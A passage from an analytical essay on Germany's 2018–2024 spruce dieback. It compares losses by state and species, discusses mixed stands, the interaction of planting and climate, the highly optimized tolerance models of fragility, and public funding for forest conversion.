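| Saxony-Anhalt | 275 | 76.7% | 10.5% | 1.6% | 1.8% |
| North Rhine-Westphalia | 1,008 | 58.7% | 16.1% | 1.7% | 1.5% |
| Hesse | 420 | 42.1% | 13.5% | 1.4% | 1.8% |
| Lower Saxony | 459 | 35.3% | 6.0% | 1.1% | 1.2% |
| Thuringia | 637 | 34.5% | 11.4% | 1.1% | 1.5% |
| Saxony | 249 | 15.0% | 10.6% | 1.2% | 1.4% |
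| Bavaria | 750 | 7.0% | 4.9% | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| Baden-Württemberg | 252 | 6.5% | 7.2% | 1.5% | 1.3% |

Bavaria lost about as much spruce as seven years of routine felling would remove. As a share of the state's spruce, that was less than a tenth of Saxony-Anhalt's loss, even though Bavaria has about 30 times as much spruce. So the amount of spruce in a state can't explain what share of it died. Site conditions probably explain some of the difference, since Bavaria includes part of the Alps, where spruce is native.

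The weather also differed between the states. *Large‐scale early‐wilting response of Central European forests to the 2018 extreme drought* (Brun, Psomas and colleagues, 2020) used satellite images to map where trees shed their leaves early in the summer of 2018. It found early shedding on about 21,500 square kilometres, especially in central and eastern Germany and the Czech Republic, and heat and lack of rain explained most of the pattern. The storm Friederike also struck mainly in the north and east, so many of the worst-hit states had both more drought and more fallen timber.

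The satellite figures also include spruce that owners felled on purpose, so a state that converts its forests quickly will appear to have lost more. *Changes in planned and unplanned canopy openings are linked in Europe's forests* separates harvests from losses to wind, fire and insects because managers choose when to harvest, while extreme weather largely drives the other losses. Routine felling could account for at most 9 percentage points of the 76.7 percent lost in Saxony-Anhalt, and conversion is unlikely to explain the rest because planners spread it over decades.

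Comparing species within one state removes some of these problems. Spruce and beech in Saxony-Anhalt went through much the same summers, but spruce lost 48 times as large a share of its area as beech did. The comparison is still imperfect, because the two species often grow on different soils and at different elevations.

Pine plantations are also uniform in age, so comparing them with spruce helps separate the effect of the species from the effect of how foresters grew it. In Brandenburg, where pine dominates 70 percent of the forest, pine lost 6.3 percent of its area, while the state's small area of spruce lost 28.1 percent. Uniform planting alone evidently did not cause losses as large as those of spruce. Pine is still vulnerable to drought, however. *One Century of Forest Monitoring Data in Switzerland* reports that deaths of both spruce and pine in lowland forests increased as conditions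 became drier, and that the effect was clearest for pine.

Bavaria's low average also includes severe local losses. Obladen, Dechering and colleagues (2021), in *Tree mortality of European beech and Norway spruce*, studied 186 spruces and 143 beeches at three low-lying sites in the north of the state. About half of the spruces died at two of them, Spessart and Hassberge. The researchers chose these sites to study mass mortality, so the figure doesn't represent lowland spruce in general. But it shows that spruce could die as fast in a state with small overall losses as anywhere else. Wegler and colleagues warn that Bavaria could reach the losses of other states under similar storms and drought.

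### Beech died too

The choice of spruce made a large difference only if a beech forest on the same land would have survived. The satellite figures suggest that it would have survived almost untouched, since beech losses ranged from 0.4 to 1.7 percent across the states. Those figures are probably too low, because beeches often die singly or lose only part of their crown, and the satellite map tends to miss such damage.

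Obladen and colleagues found that about 7 percent of the beeches died in 2018 alone at Hassberge, which had the most clay in its soil of the three sites. In the Rhön hills, where Bavaria, Hesse and Thuringia meet, beech deaths after the droughts of 2018 and 2019 were widespread but very patchy, according to *Satellite data track spatial and temporal declines in European beech forest canopy*. The deaths were unexpected because northern Bavaria is in the core of the species' range and forecasts had predicted steady growth there. Kölling's climate envelopes had also favoured beech.

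These deaths weaken the claim that natural forest would have been safe, but at Hassberge the spruces still died at about seven times the rate of the beeches. Wegler and colleagues describe drought damage in beech and oak stands as often partial, slow and sometimes reversible, while beetles in a conifer stand usually kill most of the trees quickly. A beech forest on the same ground would probably have been visibly damaged but survived.

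### Spruce in its natural range

Spruce can die in large numbers even in places that suit it. *Patterns of late spring frost leaf damage and recovery* (Menzel, Helm and Zang, 2015) describes a stand at 807 metres in the Bavarian Forest National Park, where the average temperature is 5.1 °C and about 1,200 millimetres of rain fall a year. In 1990 about 70 percent of the stand was spruce, roughly 100 years old, and most of the rest was beech. A storm that year and a series of exceptionally warm summers set off several beetle outbreaks, which killed a large proportion of the spruces.

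These trees grew among other species in the kind of cool, wet climate that spruce prefers. An outbreak can therefore kill most of the spruce even in a mixed stand on a cool site. The example is imperfect, because the spruces were of similar age and earlier foresters may have increased their share of the stand. By 2011, young spruce and beech 6 to 8 metres tall were growing under the dead trunks.

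The upper Harz would be an even better test, because spruce is native there and the Harz was among the first regions to lose large areas in 2018, but the state and district totals combine the natural spruce near the summits with the plantations below. Even separate figures would be hard to interpret, because beetles from the plantations could have overwhelmed the natural stands. In that case, the planting would have contributed to the death of native trees too.

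Austria had two outbreaks, first in the lowlands and then in the mountains. Wegler and colleagues cite records of a first wave in northern forests below 600 metres from 2015 to 2018. It took 2.6 percent of the standing timber in its worst year. A second wave followed in the southern mountains in 2021 and 2022, after storms and heavy snow had broken trees, and peaked at 2.4 percent. It was warm enough for two generations of beetles as high as 1,400 metres. Cool sites thus protected spruce to some extent, but less as the climate warmed.

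### What mixing does

Results on mixed stands seem to conflict. Ehrminger and colleagues found only a small benefit, but Neuner, Albrecht and colleagues found a large one in *Survival of Norway spruce remains higher in mixed stands*. They modelled spruce and beech survival using records of almost 65,000 trees from a Europe-wide survey of forest damage. In an unfavourable future climate, a spruce's modelled chance of surviving to age 120 fell by 24 percent in a pure stand, but by only 7 percent with more trees of other species around it.

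Ehrminger and colleagues measured whether a stand had any damage in a year, while Neuner and colleagues measured whether individual trees survived. A mixed stand can have beetles nearly as often as a pure one and still lose far fewer trees. In a hypothetical example, the yearly chance of an outbreak is 4 percent in pure spruce and 3 percent where spruce makes up 30 percent of the trees, and an outbreak kills every spruce in the stand. The pure stand then loses an average of 4 percent of its trees a year, and the mixed stand loses 0.9 percent. Most of that difference is because the mixed stand has fewer spruces.

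Honkaniemi, Rammer and Seidl (2020), in *Norway spruce at the trailing edge*, tested the effects of the amount of spruce and its arrangement separately by simulating a 9,183-hectare landscape in the lowlands of eastern Austria. Spruce would naturally make up less than 5 percent of the trees there, but it now accounts for 45 percent of the timber. They set its share at 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50 percent and either scattered it through mixed stands, grouped it in pure clumps about 514 metres apart (the farthest a beetle flies in the model), or put it all in one block on the highest ground. They simulated each of the 15 resulting landscapes over 190 years, 20 times under each of five climates.

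They scored each landscape by

R = (yearly growth − yearly losses) / average timber stock under the old climate

where all quantities refer to spruce and losses include felling. A positive R means that the spruce held its own. In mixed stands it did so in every future climate except the hottest and driest. In the single block R was negative in all of them, even though this spruce had the coolest sites in the landscape. How the spruce was arranged mattered more than how much of it there was.

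The amount of spruce still mattered. When the researchers raised its share from 10 to 50 percent under moderate warming, beetle damage in the mixed landscape rose to 11 times its former level. Since there was only five times as much spruce, the risk per tree roughly doubled. In the single block, damage rose only about fivefold, so the risk per tree changed little, because each spruce there already stood among other spruces.

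Beetles did the least damage in the clumps, less even than in the mixed stands, which suggests that the distance between spruces affected beetle damage more than the presence of other species did. Mixed stands did best overall partly because they lost less timber to wind. The results may overstate the benefit of mixing because the model did not yet include the drought trigger that Das and colleagues later needed to reproduce the Czech outbreak.

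Berthelot, Frühbrodt and colleagues (2021), in *Tree diversity reduces the risk of bark beetle infestation*, used the 2018 drought to test whether mixing tree species reduces beetle attacks. In 2013 researchers had planted about 20,000 seedlings near Freiburg, in plots of one, two, four or six species. The drought brought an outbreak of the six-toothed spruce bark beetle, a smaller relative of the species behind the dieback. The team checked 2,870 conifers for boreholes that winter. Spruce and larch were less likely to have them in more diverse plots, although the result for spruce could be due to chance. Pine was more likely to have them in more diverse plots, probably because beetles spread to it from the spruce and larch.

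Unlike in forest surveys, the planting was random with respect to site, but the trees were only about six years old. Each plot covered only 13 square metres and spruce beetles fly hundreds of metres, so a beetle in a mixed plot was never far from more spruce. This may be why a tree's position in the experiment mattered more than the diversity of its plot.

Mixing may also help against the drought itself. In Kranzberg Forest, natural droughts reduced growth 20 to 50 percent less in spruces standing among beeches than in spruces standing among other spruces. This finding concerns only growth, and beetles killed many spruces that had been growing well. *Influence of management on susceptibility of Nordic boreal forests to damage* notes that mixed stands spread the risk among several kinds of damage but can attract more browsing animals.

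### Why the blame has no fixed shares

In 2011 Rupert Seidl and two colleagues estimated how much climate change and changes in the forests (more forest, more conifers and more standing timber) had each contributed to the rise in storm, beetle and fire damage in Europe between 1958 and 2001. They found that the two contributions were of the same order of magnitude, and that damage was worst when bad weather hit vulnerable forests. Climate was the main reason for the increase in area burnt, while changes in the forests had a particularly strong influence on wind and beetle damage.

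*Emergent vulnerability to climate-driven disturbances in European forests* covers 1979 to 2018 and reaches a somewhat different result. It finds that forest features and local climate together explain where forests were most vulnerable, but that the upward trend over time came from warming, which weakened trees' defences against insects, especially in the far north. The two estimates are compatible. Europe's forests changed greatly in the decades after 1958, but much of that change was in place by the end of the century, so it could contribute heavily to each year's damage without explaining the upward trend.

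Neither estimate gives the share of the German losses that was due to planting, and there may be no such number. Suppose that planting spruce doubles the damage, that a hotter climate also doubles it, and that the two effects multiply. Damage then rises from 1 to 4. Planting alone would have added 1 and the climate alone would have added 1, which leaves 1 unit that needed both. In general, if planting raises damage by a fraction a and climate by a fraction b, the total increase is

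(1 + a)(1 + b) − 1 = a + b + ab

The last term, ab, can't be attributed to either cause alone. It is negligible when the effects are small, but when they are large it can exceed the other two terms combined.

Losses in two of the states show how large the combined effect of species and location can be. Beech lost 1.3 percent of its area in Bavaria and 1.6 percent in Saxony-Anhalt. Spruce lost 7.0 percent in Bavaria and 76.7 percent in Saxony-Anhalt, the latter 75.4 points more than beech in Bavaria.

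| Order of the comparison | Points due to species | Points due to place |
|---|---|---|
| Change the species first, then the place | 5.7 | 69.7 |
| Change the place first, then the species | 75.1 | 0.3 |
| Average of the two orders | 40.4 | 35.0 |

The choice of species accounts for 8 percent of the difference or nearly all of it, depending on whether species or place is changed first in the calculation. Averaging the two results gives 54 percent, but this is only a convention for dividing the joint effect. "Place" covers everything else that differed between the two states, including drought, storms, soils and felling.

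The shares due to planting and climate can add up to more than 100 percent. Spruce losses in Saxony-Anhalt would have been 98 percent lower if spruce had lost as little as the state's beech, and 91 percent lower if it had lost as little as spruce in Bavaria. These shares overlap because most of the loss depended on both the planting and the climate, so removing either one would have prevented it.

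Premise 4 depends on two comparisons rather than on percentages, and for lowland spruce both mostly support it. Disturbance affected little of the timber under the old conditions in the Czech landscape that Das and colleagues studied. After conditions changed, beech and oak mostly survived in the same regions where spruce died. The premise is weaker for mountain spruce, which has died in large outbreaks even though nobody had planted it in the wrong place. The evidence is also much stronger that the choice of species contributed than that the uniformity of the stands did, although popular accounts tend to blame monoculture.

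## Whether optimization makes a system fragile

People who use the dieback as a warning conclude from it that tuning a system to past conditions generally makes it fragile. Lowland spruce seems to fit, since its losses depended on both the choice of tree and a change in the climate. But a choice can turn out badly for several reasons, and only some of them are arguments against optimizing.

### A choice between two trees

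Suppose a forester can plant species A, which yields 10 in the old climate and 2 in a new one, or species B, which yields 7 in both. If q is the chance that the new climate arrives before harvest, the expected yield of A is

10(1 − q) + 2q = 10 − 8q

A's expected yield is more than 7 as long as q is below 3/8, or 37.5 percent. If q is 20 percent, the expected yield is 8.4, and a forester who wants the most timber on average should plant A, although he will harvest only 2 one time in five.

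Someone who sees only the failed stand can't tell whether the forester made a mistake. He may have had the wrong objective. If he had a loan to repay and any harvest below 4 would bankrupt him, he needed a safe harvest more than a high average, and B was the better tree. He may have had the wrong forecast, for instance if he put q at 5 percent when the evidence supported 50. Or he may have made a sound bet and lost, in which case another forester with the same information should still plant A.

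The German spruce case has some of all three. Foresters who planted in 1955 had no sign that summer air would become drier, so their bet on the climate was defensible. Anyone who planted pure spruce in a warm lowland after Kölling published his climate envelopes in 2007 was relying on a doubtful forecast.

The yield tables led foresters to pursue the wrong objective, because they count only the timber in stands that survive. At the old disturbance rate in the Czech landscape that Das and colleagues studied, about two thirds of stands would have reached age 80. If the lost stands yielded nothing, A's average yield would be 6.7 rather than 10, and B would be the better choice. This exaggerates the problem, since owners can sell damaged timber and B would lose some stands too. Still, a forester who counts only surviving stands can choose the wrong tree even in a stable climate.

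### Carlson and Doyle's forest

The conflict between high yield and safety in the numbers for A and B is an assumption. Carlson and Doyle (1999), in *Highly optimized tolerance*, argued that such a conflict arises on its own when people design a system, or evolution shapes it, for high performance under a known hazard. In their account, these systems cope well with the uncertainties they were built for but are extremely sensitive to design flaws and unexpected disturbances. Their examples include power grids, computer networks and living organisms, and they used a model of a forest to illustrate the idea.

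A shorter paper by Carlson and Doyle, also called *Highly Optimized Tolerance*, describes the forest as a grid of 32 by 32 cells, each of which is empty or holds a tree. One spark lands on the grid. If it hits an empty cell, nothing happens. If it hits a tree, the fire burns the whole connected cluster, meaning every tree it can reach by moving between cells that share a side. The yield is the average density of trees left after the spark:

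Y = ρ − ⟨f⟩

Here ρ is the share of cells with trees before the fire, and ⟨f⟩ is the share of the grid that burns on average.

If trees are planted at random, planting more of them raises the yield only up to a certain density. On a large grid, once trees fill more than about 59 percent of the cells, one connected cluster extends across the whole forest. At a density of 80 percent, nearly every tree belongs to that cluster. A spark then has about an 80 percent chance of hitting it and burning about 80 percent of the grid. The expected loss is therefore about 0.64, which leaves a yield of about 0.8 − 0.64 = 0.16, compared with zero on a full grid.

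A designer can do much better by leaving lines of cells empty as firebreaks. Carlson and Doyle started with an empty grid and added trees one at a time, always in the cell that gave the highest expected yield. This required knowing how likely a spark was in each cell, which they suggest a designer could learn from past fires. The procedure produced compact blocks of trees with clear barriers between them, and yields above 0.9. According to the abstract of the published version, *Highly Optimized Tolerance* (2000), even a small amount of design is enough to produce forests of this kind.

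### What happens when the sparks move

The best firebreaks are close together where sparks are common and far apart where they are rare. Newman, Girvan and Farmer (2002), in *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion*, derived the exact rule. Let p be the density of sparks at some place and s the size of the block of trees there, as a share of the forest. For each unit of land, the expected fire loss is p·s, and the firebreaks take up 2c/√s, where c depends on their width and the shape of the blocks. Large blocks lose more trees in a fire, while small ones need more firebreaks. The total cost is lowest when

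s = (c / p)^(2/3)

Where sparks are one eighth as common, blocks should therefore be four times as large.

Suppose that eight ninths of all sparks land in the western half of a forest and the rest in the eastern half. For a suitable c, the rule gives 20 western blocks, each covering 2.5 percent of the forest, and 5 eastern blocks of 10 percent each. The same length of firebreak could divide the forest into 22 or 23 equal blocks of about 4.4 percent each.

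| Where sparks land | Expected loss with tuned blocks | Expected loss with equal blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Eight ninths in the west, as assumed | 3.3% | 4.4% |
| Evenly across the forest | 6.3% | 4.4% |
| Eight ninths in the east | 9.2% | 4.4% |

The tuned forest loses less as long as at least 74 percent of sparks land in the west, so it takes more than a moderate shift to make it the worse design. Past fires would give little warning that this could happen, because eight out of nine would have burned only a small western block.

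Carlson and Doyle describe the same weakness on their grid. When they designed a forest for sparks concentrated in one area and then scattered the sparks evenly, large fires became more common than small ones. A single tree growing in a firebreak can also let fire spread to the next block. In a randomly planted forest, neither change would affect the typical size of fires. They point out that a designer can guard against such changes by planting fewer trees than would give the highest yield.

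### A forester who fears ruin

Newman and colleagues objected that maximizing yield is dangerous even if the sparks never move. The best design for average yield includes some very large blocks, and sooner or later one of them burns. They therefore changed the objective. Their forester values an outcome in which a share s of the forest burns at

u(s) = (1 − s)^α / α

With α = 1, he cares only about the average. When α is below 1, he gives extra weight to large losses. At α = −3, a fire that burns three quarters of the forest counts nine times as much as one that burns half, and losing the whole forest is infinitely bad.

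On a grid of 128 by 128 cells, the average yield was 0.904 with α = 1. The risk-averse designs yielded 0.900 with α = −3 and 0.888 with α = −5, which is 0.4 and 1.8 percent less, and they eliminated the danger of losing the whole forest. Judging by this result, much of the fragility in Carlson and Doyle's forest comes from maximizing the average yield, and a designer could avoid it by optimizing for something else.

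Newman and colleagues conjectured, but did not test, that their designs also hold up when sparks start falling in different places, because the largest blocks are smaller. They are probably right, but a risk-averse forester would still put his largest blocks where he expects the fewest sparks.

They also warned that safety could require giving up more in other models, and it does in the choice between A and B. Suppose the forester values a harvest by its logarithm, another common way to express risk aversion, and the chance of the new climate is 20 percent. His best plan is to plant about 65 percent of the land with A and the rest with B. If the species don't affect each other, his average harvest falls by nearly 6 percent, from 8.4 to 7.9, while his harvest in the new climate rises from 2 to 3.7. Some owners would consider that a large loss in average harvest, though anyone who goes bankrupt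 with a harvest below 4 would need to plant even more B.

### Where the spruce forests differ from the model

Carlson and Doyle called their model "at best remotely connected with forest management". Its fires also don't closely match real ones. Newman and colleagues calculated that fires at least four times as large should be about eight times as rare in the model, but in records of actual forest fires they are only about twice as rare.

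The spruce forests differ from the model even more. The model's tuned forest is fragile because its barriers are in the wrong places for the new sparks, whereas large areas of German spruce had hardly any barriers. Nobody designed the spruce forests with barriers against beetles, and ordinary firebreaks would not have worked, because beetles can fly hundreds of metres.

A forester who relied on yield tables was in effect maximizing ρ, the number of trees, without subtracting ⟨f⟩, the expected loss. On Carlson and Doyle's grid, maximizing ρ alone means planting every cell, and the first spark then burns the whole forest. By this standard, the spruce forests were not optimized enough, because the foresters knew about storms and beetles but left them out of their calculations.

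Carlson and Doyle also suggest that small changes to the layout of their kind of system should radically change its behaviour. Pure spruce stands fit this description poorly. In the model of Ehrminger and colleagues, replacing a fifth of the spruce with other trees hardly changed the risk of beetle damage.

However, a full grid burns down with its first spark, while many spruce forests lasted for generations. Fire in the model always spreads to every connected tree. In ordinary years, beetles mostly killed trees that were already weak, and their offspring could not overcome the healthy ones nearby. Storms and drought let infestations spread farther, and did so across much of the country at once. The model cannot represent this because only the location of the sparks can change.

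One feature of highly optimized tolerance does fit spruce. The species withstands frost and browsing deer, the obvious dangers on a bare clearing in 1947, but is vulnerable to drought and beetles, which mattered more once the trees were old.

### Keeping nature steady

Holling and Meffe (1996), in *Command and control and the pathology of natural resource management*, argue that a managed ecosystem loses its capacity to absorb shocks when managers reduce its natural variation. Early success makes the problem worse, because agencies stop monitoring the ecosystem and concentrate on controlling it more efficiently, while industries invest on the assumption that supply will stay steady.

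*Engineering Resilience versus Ecological Resilience* (Holling, 1996) distinguishes two meanings of resilience: how quickly a system returns to normal after a disturbance, and how large a disturbance it can absorb before it turns into a different kind of system. Managers who pursue constant production can speed up a system's recovery while reducing the size of the disturbance it can absorb.

His example from the grasslands of eastern and southern Africa resembles the choice between A and B. Some of the grasses grow fast but suffer in drought, and others have deep roots and survive it. Wild herds used to graze the land heavily from time to time, which favoured the deep-rooted grasses for a while and allowed both groups to persist. Ranchers replaced these bursts with steady, moderate grazing. The fast-growing grasses gradually took over, which made the land more productive but eventually left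 it so vulnerable that a drought could turn it into scrub. Unlike the foresters, who chose spruce, the ranchers did not choose the drought-sensitive grasses, which spread because of the steady grazing.

Holling's other main example is the spruce budworm, a caterpillar that eats the needles of conifers in eastern Canada. Spraying in the 1950s and 1960s kept the trees alive and encouraged companies to build more pulp mills. It also left moderate infestations over large areas of increasingly uniform forest, which needed more and more spraying. In the late 1970s, an inventory in New Brunswick showed that there would not be enough timber for the existing mills.

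German foresters also suppressed beetle outbreaks, with DDT around 1950 and with salvage logging before and since. That may have kept more uniform stands alive until they reached the age that beetles prefer, though its contribution to the later losses is a guess. The stands were uniform mainly because foresters had planted them that way and then cut out the beech, a practice well documented in places such as South Baden.

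The general theory is also hard to test because, as Cox (2016) observes in *The Pathology of Command and Control*, even its best-known advocates stated it informally and inconsistently. He adds that some of the practices it condemns are sometimes unavoidable or even desirable. Carpenter, Brock and colleagues (2015), in *Allowing variance may enlarge the safe operating space for exploited ecosystems*, examined a more precise version in mathematical models of a lake, a harvested wild population and a rangeland. They conclude that measures which reduce variation over two to four years can do long-term harm if managers keep applying them, partly because they can remove the pressures that build tolerance of stress.

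The phrase "command and control" fits only part of German forestry. *Comment on 'In complexity we trust'* (2023), by Bingham, Van Kleunen and colleagues including Thomas Knoke, uses German spruce monocultures as an example of "emergent simplicity", in which many owners with similar knowledge and incentives independently make the same choice without anyone planning the result. *Noncooperatively Optimized Tolerance* (2011) similarly replaces the single designer in Carlson and Doyle's model with many self-interested players. The many-player account describes small private woods better than the state forests, where officials set species targets and foresters removed beech for decades, but a forest can lose its variety either way.

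### When optimizing makes a system fragile

Optimizing makes a system fragile if three things are true at once. The option with the highest score does worse than some alternative when conditions change, the score leaves out or understates the risk of that change, and the system has no reserve to absorb the loss.

#### A real trade-off

If a third species yielded 10 in the old climate and 7 in the new one, a forester who planted it could have both high yield and safety. *Fragility Limits Performance in Complex Networks* (Pasqualetti, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) shows that no such option exists at the limit for networks with linear dynamics. General measures of their performance and robustness trade off against each other, so no design can maximize both. *Complexity and robustness* (2002), a later paper on highly optimized tolerance, claims more broadly that in complex systems a highly structured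 interior and "robust yet fragile" behaviour inevitably occur together. Even if the best possible designs always have some fragility, many real systems are far from the best and could improve in both performance and robustness.

Spruce owners did face a trade-off between income and risk, but how much income they had to give up to reduce risk varied. An owner who gave up spruce altogether would have lost a lot of income, but Knoke's least risky mix was less than half spruce. In South Baden, foresters could have kept self-seeded beech at almost no cost, so they probably gained little from making the stands pure.

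#### An omitted risk

Banks often measure risk by value-at-risk, the loss they expect to exceed in only, say, 5 percent of cases. It doesn't measure how bad those cases are. *Robustness in the Optimization of Risk Measures* (2018) proves that value-at-risk has the poorest possible robustness when someone optimizes for it, because the best solution always has a jump at exactly the point beyond which value-at-risk ignores the size of losses.

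A small error in the forecast can reverse the choice between A and B. If the chance of the new climate is 4 percent, a forester who ignores the worst 5 percent of cases counts A's yield as 10 and plants A. He would do so even if A yielded nothing in the new climate. If the chance is 6 percent, he counts A's yield as 2 and plants B.

Yield tables are cruder still, because they leave out every stand that fails. Spruce therefore meets this condition wherever foresters relied on them. Leaving out failed stands explains less about why Germany had so much spruce overall, because Knoke's calculation included the risk of failure and still favoured a mix with plenty of spruce.

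Including a risk in the optimization does not remove it, either. A forester who plants A after considering a 20 percent chance of the new climate has accepted the danger. His forest is as fragile as one whose owner never thought about the climate, but he can plan for a poor harvest, for example by saving money.

#### No reserve

Holling found a counterexample to his own theory in warm-blooded animals, which keep their body temperature almost constant and close to the lethal level. By his figures, cold-blooded land animals can survive internal temperatures across a range of about 40 °C, cold-blooded water animals across 30 °C, and warm-blooded animals across only 20 °C. Tighter regulation does come with less tolerance, as his theory implies, yet birds and mammals have flourished. Holling attributes this to five overlapping ways of controlling temperature, including evaporation and heat production.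 None is very efficient, but they work under different conditions, so one can take over where another fails.

The spruce forests had few such reserves. Where foresters had cut out the beech, no other species could take over when the spruce died. There were enough crews, trucks and log storage for an average year, but not for 2020. Bavaria's forest owners relied heavily on spruce timber, so many lost income when their trees died.

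But some forests still had reserves. Where enough young trees were growing under the old ones, the forest survived when the old trees died. The third condition therefore holds for only some spruce stands, even among those that lost most of their old trees.

### Failure without optimization

Systems that nobody optimized fail too. In Carlson and Doyle's comparison, the random forest had the largest fires on average, although it had the fewest trees. Spruces a farmer planted out of habit were as attractive to beetles as those a state forester had chosen by calculation. Bingham and colleagues point out that complex natural systems can become fragile when they meet a new threat, and that in one well-known experiment, grassland with few species withstood drought better than grassland with many. The dieback is evidence against optimizing only if the foresters would have planted something safer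 had they not optimized. On a bare clearing full of deer, they might well have planted spruce anyway.

Foresters can also make robustness the objective. Doing so produces the equal blocks in the spark example, since no other layout with the same length of firebreak has a smaller worst-case loss. Bingham and colleagues list several methods for real forests. Portfolio theory spreads an investment over assets that don't lose value at the same time. Stochastic programming weighs good results under expected conditions against keeping options open for unlikely ones. Robust optimization looks for the plan with the best worst-case result, which is useful when nobody can say how likely each future is.

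All of these methods still depend on which futures the planner considers. In the engineering examples of *A Data-driven Approach to Risk-aware Robust Design* (2025), designs made for the worst case held up better than designs fitted closely to the data, but the data determined what counted as the worst case. Alderson and Doyle (2010), in *Contrasting Views of Complexity and Their Implications For Network-Centric Infrastructures*, add that the complexity people build into a system to make it robust can itself create new fragility.

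Species B, with the same yield in both climates, is therefore an idealization. The closest species in Kölling's comparison was beech, and some beeches also died in the drought.

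## Forest conversion and the choice of trees for an uncertain climate

No tree that German foresters can plant does equally well in every climate, and after 2018 they had to choose trees for a large area. Umweltbundesamt's *FW-R-1* (2023) puts the land that needed new trees after the drought at about 285,000 hectares, with as much as 540,000 expected by 2023. Much of the surviving spruce also stood on unsuitable sites, so governments wanted owners to speed up forest conversion.

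### Public money and its conditions

From 2014 to 2017, public spending on conversion averaged only €25.1 million a year, according to a government answer to the Deutscher Bundestag, the federal parliament. In 2018 the federal and state governments added a budget line for extreme-weather damage to the GAK, their joint scheme for supporting farming and forestry. In September 2019 the federal government promised nearly €550 million over four years (Bayerische Staatsregierung, *Weichenstellung für den Erhalt unserer Wälder*, 2019). The states' share brought the package to €800 million (SMEKUL, Saxony's environment ministry, *800 Millionen Euro für den deutschen Wald*, 2019). Orth's *Committed to forests* (2021) gives a total of €1.5 billion by April 2021.

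The early programmes, including a €500 million premium for forest owners in 2020 and 2021, dealt mainly with the immediate damage, according to *Waldflächen ohne Nutzung* (2023). A newer federal programme has €900 million to spend by the end of 2026 and pays private and municipal owners for the way they manage their forest. They have to enrol all of it and keep to the conditions for at least ten years. BMEL's *Bekanntmachung der Richtlinie für Zuwendungen zu einem klimaangepassten Waldmanagement* (2022) lists twelve conditions, and these do most to shape the next forest:

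- Young trees must grow under the old ones for at least five or seven years before harvest, depending on the stand.
- Natural regeneration, meaning seedlings that nobody planted, has priority wherever climate-resilient and mostly site-native species establish themselves.
- Owners who plant must follow their state's species recommendations, and at least 51 percent of the trees must be site-native.
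- Owners may not clear-cut 0.3 hectares or more. They may still fell dead and dying trees after an outbreak if they leave at least a tenth of the wood.
- Owners of more than 100 hectares must leave 5 percent of their forest unused for 20 years.

"Site-native" trees are those that would grow on the site without human influence. The state recommendations come from regional research institutes. Saxony-Anhalt, Hesse and Lower Saxony share one institute, while Bavaria, Thuringia and North Rhine-Westphalia each have their own, so the advice can differ between neighboring states with the same climate.

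Owners who meet the first eleven conditions receive €85 per hectare a year. Those who also leave land unused receive €100 per hectare for their first 500 hectares and less for the rest.

### What conversion costs and how fast it goes

A Thünen Institute risk analysis, reported in *Forest damage due to drought and heat* (Bolte, Sanders and Wellbrock, 2024), found that 2.85 million hectares, a quarter of Germany's forest, are particularly sensitive to drought and pests because of the species growing there. Converting these stands would cost between €13 billion and €43 billion over 30 years, or about €4,600 to €15,100 per hectare.

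Owners would have to convert 95,000 hectares a year to finish forest conversion by 2050, about four times the recent rate. Bolte, Danescu and colleagues (2022), in *Klimawandel*, put the recent rate at 22,000 hectares a year, and at that pace the work would take about 130 years. According to Umweltbundesamt, many private owners convert their forests without applying for subsidies, so the true rate may be higher if this figure misses them.

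Bauhus, in *Anpassungsfähige Wälder*, puts forest businesses' losses from 2018 to 2020 at €12.8 billion. Science Media Center's *Wie gelingt der klimaresiliente Umbau der Wälder?* (2022) cites a forestry council estimate of €15 billion. Three years of damage therefore cost about as much as the lowest estimate for 30 years of conversion. This doesn't prove that conversion pays for itself, because mixed forests also suffer losses and the highest conversion estimate is more than three times the lowest.

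The federal payments probably don't cover an average owner's costs. At €85 per hectare a year, an owner receives €850 per hectare of forest over ten years. If a quarter of the forest needs conversion, as in the country as a whole, that comes to €3,400 per hectare converted, compared with a cost of at least €4,600 in the Thünen estimate. The owner also has to pay to meet the other conditions.

### Four states with different problems

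Forestry support through the GAK and related programmes rose from €76.9 million in 2019 to €271.8 million in 2022, then fell to €258.2 million in 2023 and €175.8 million in 2024. These totals come from the 2019, 2022, 2023 and 2024 editions of BMEL's *GAK Berichterstattung* and include all kinds of forestry support, most of which goes to private and municipal forests. The table compares them with the spruce losses that Wegler and colleagues measured.

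| State | Spruce area lost, 2018–2024 (ha) | Support in 2019 (€ million) | Support in 2022–2024 (€ million) | 2022–2024 support per hectare lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bavaria | 75,000 | 24.7 | 239.9 | €3,200 |
| Saxony-Anhalt | 27,500 | 4.5 | 38.8 | €1,410 |
| Thuringia | 63,700 | 3.2 | 39.1 | €610 |
| North Rhine-Westphalia | 100,800 | 6.6 | 39.4 | €390 |

Funding was not proportional to the damage. The figure for North Rhine-Westphalia is probably too low, because some states also run programmes with their own money. Bavaria's lead in funding is still large, likely in part because it has far more living forest to convert. The federal management programme widens the gap because it pays for managed forest whether or not trees have died there. It set aside 23 percent of its 2022 budget for Bavaria and 10 percent for North Rhine-Westphalia.

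*Einordnung wichtiger Ergebnisse der Bundeswaldinventur 2022 in Bezug auf waldpolitische Handlungsfelder* (Bauhus, Dieter and colleagues, 2024) assesses the 2022 national forest inventory for the federal government's forest policy council. Between 2012 and 2022, the volume of living spruce timber fell by 74 percent in Saxony-Anhalt and 51 percent in North Rhine-Westphalia, but by only 2.9 percent in Bavaria. Owners in the first two states mostly have to restock bare ground, and sawmills there may run short of softwood. Bavarian owners can still plant beech and fir under living spruce. The council wants owners in regions like Bavaria to harvest vulnerable spruce sooner, while it still sells at a normal price.

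Thuringia also lost much of its spruce. Dörrer describes foresters there who fell trees as soon as beetles infest them and see the cleared ground as a chance to plant a mixed forest. Federal money for such work became uncertain after the Federal Constitutional Court's budget ruling of 2023. Officials in Rhineland-Palatinate were waiting to learn how much they would still receive, according to a document of the state's parliament.

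### Leaving the dead trees standing

The Harz National Park, in Lower Saxony and Saxony-Anhalt, did not fight the beetles and left the dead spruces in place. Birch and willow came up first, because birds and wind carry their seeds a long way. Staff are reintroducing beech, so the choice of species is not left entirely to nature. Dead trunks shade the ground and keep it moist, and leaving them saves the cost of felling and planting. But the owner gets no timber, and falling trunks endanger anyone who works there later.

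Unlike national parks, most forest owners depend on timber income. According to NRW.BANK, North Rhine-Westphalia's development bank, a further federal programme now pays for leaving dead wood on damaged sites.

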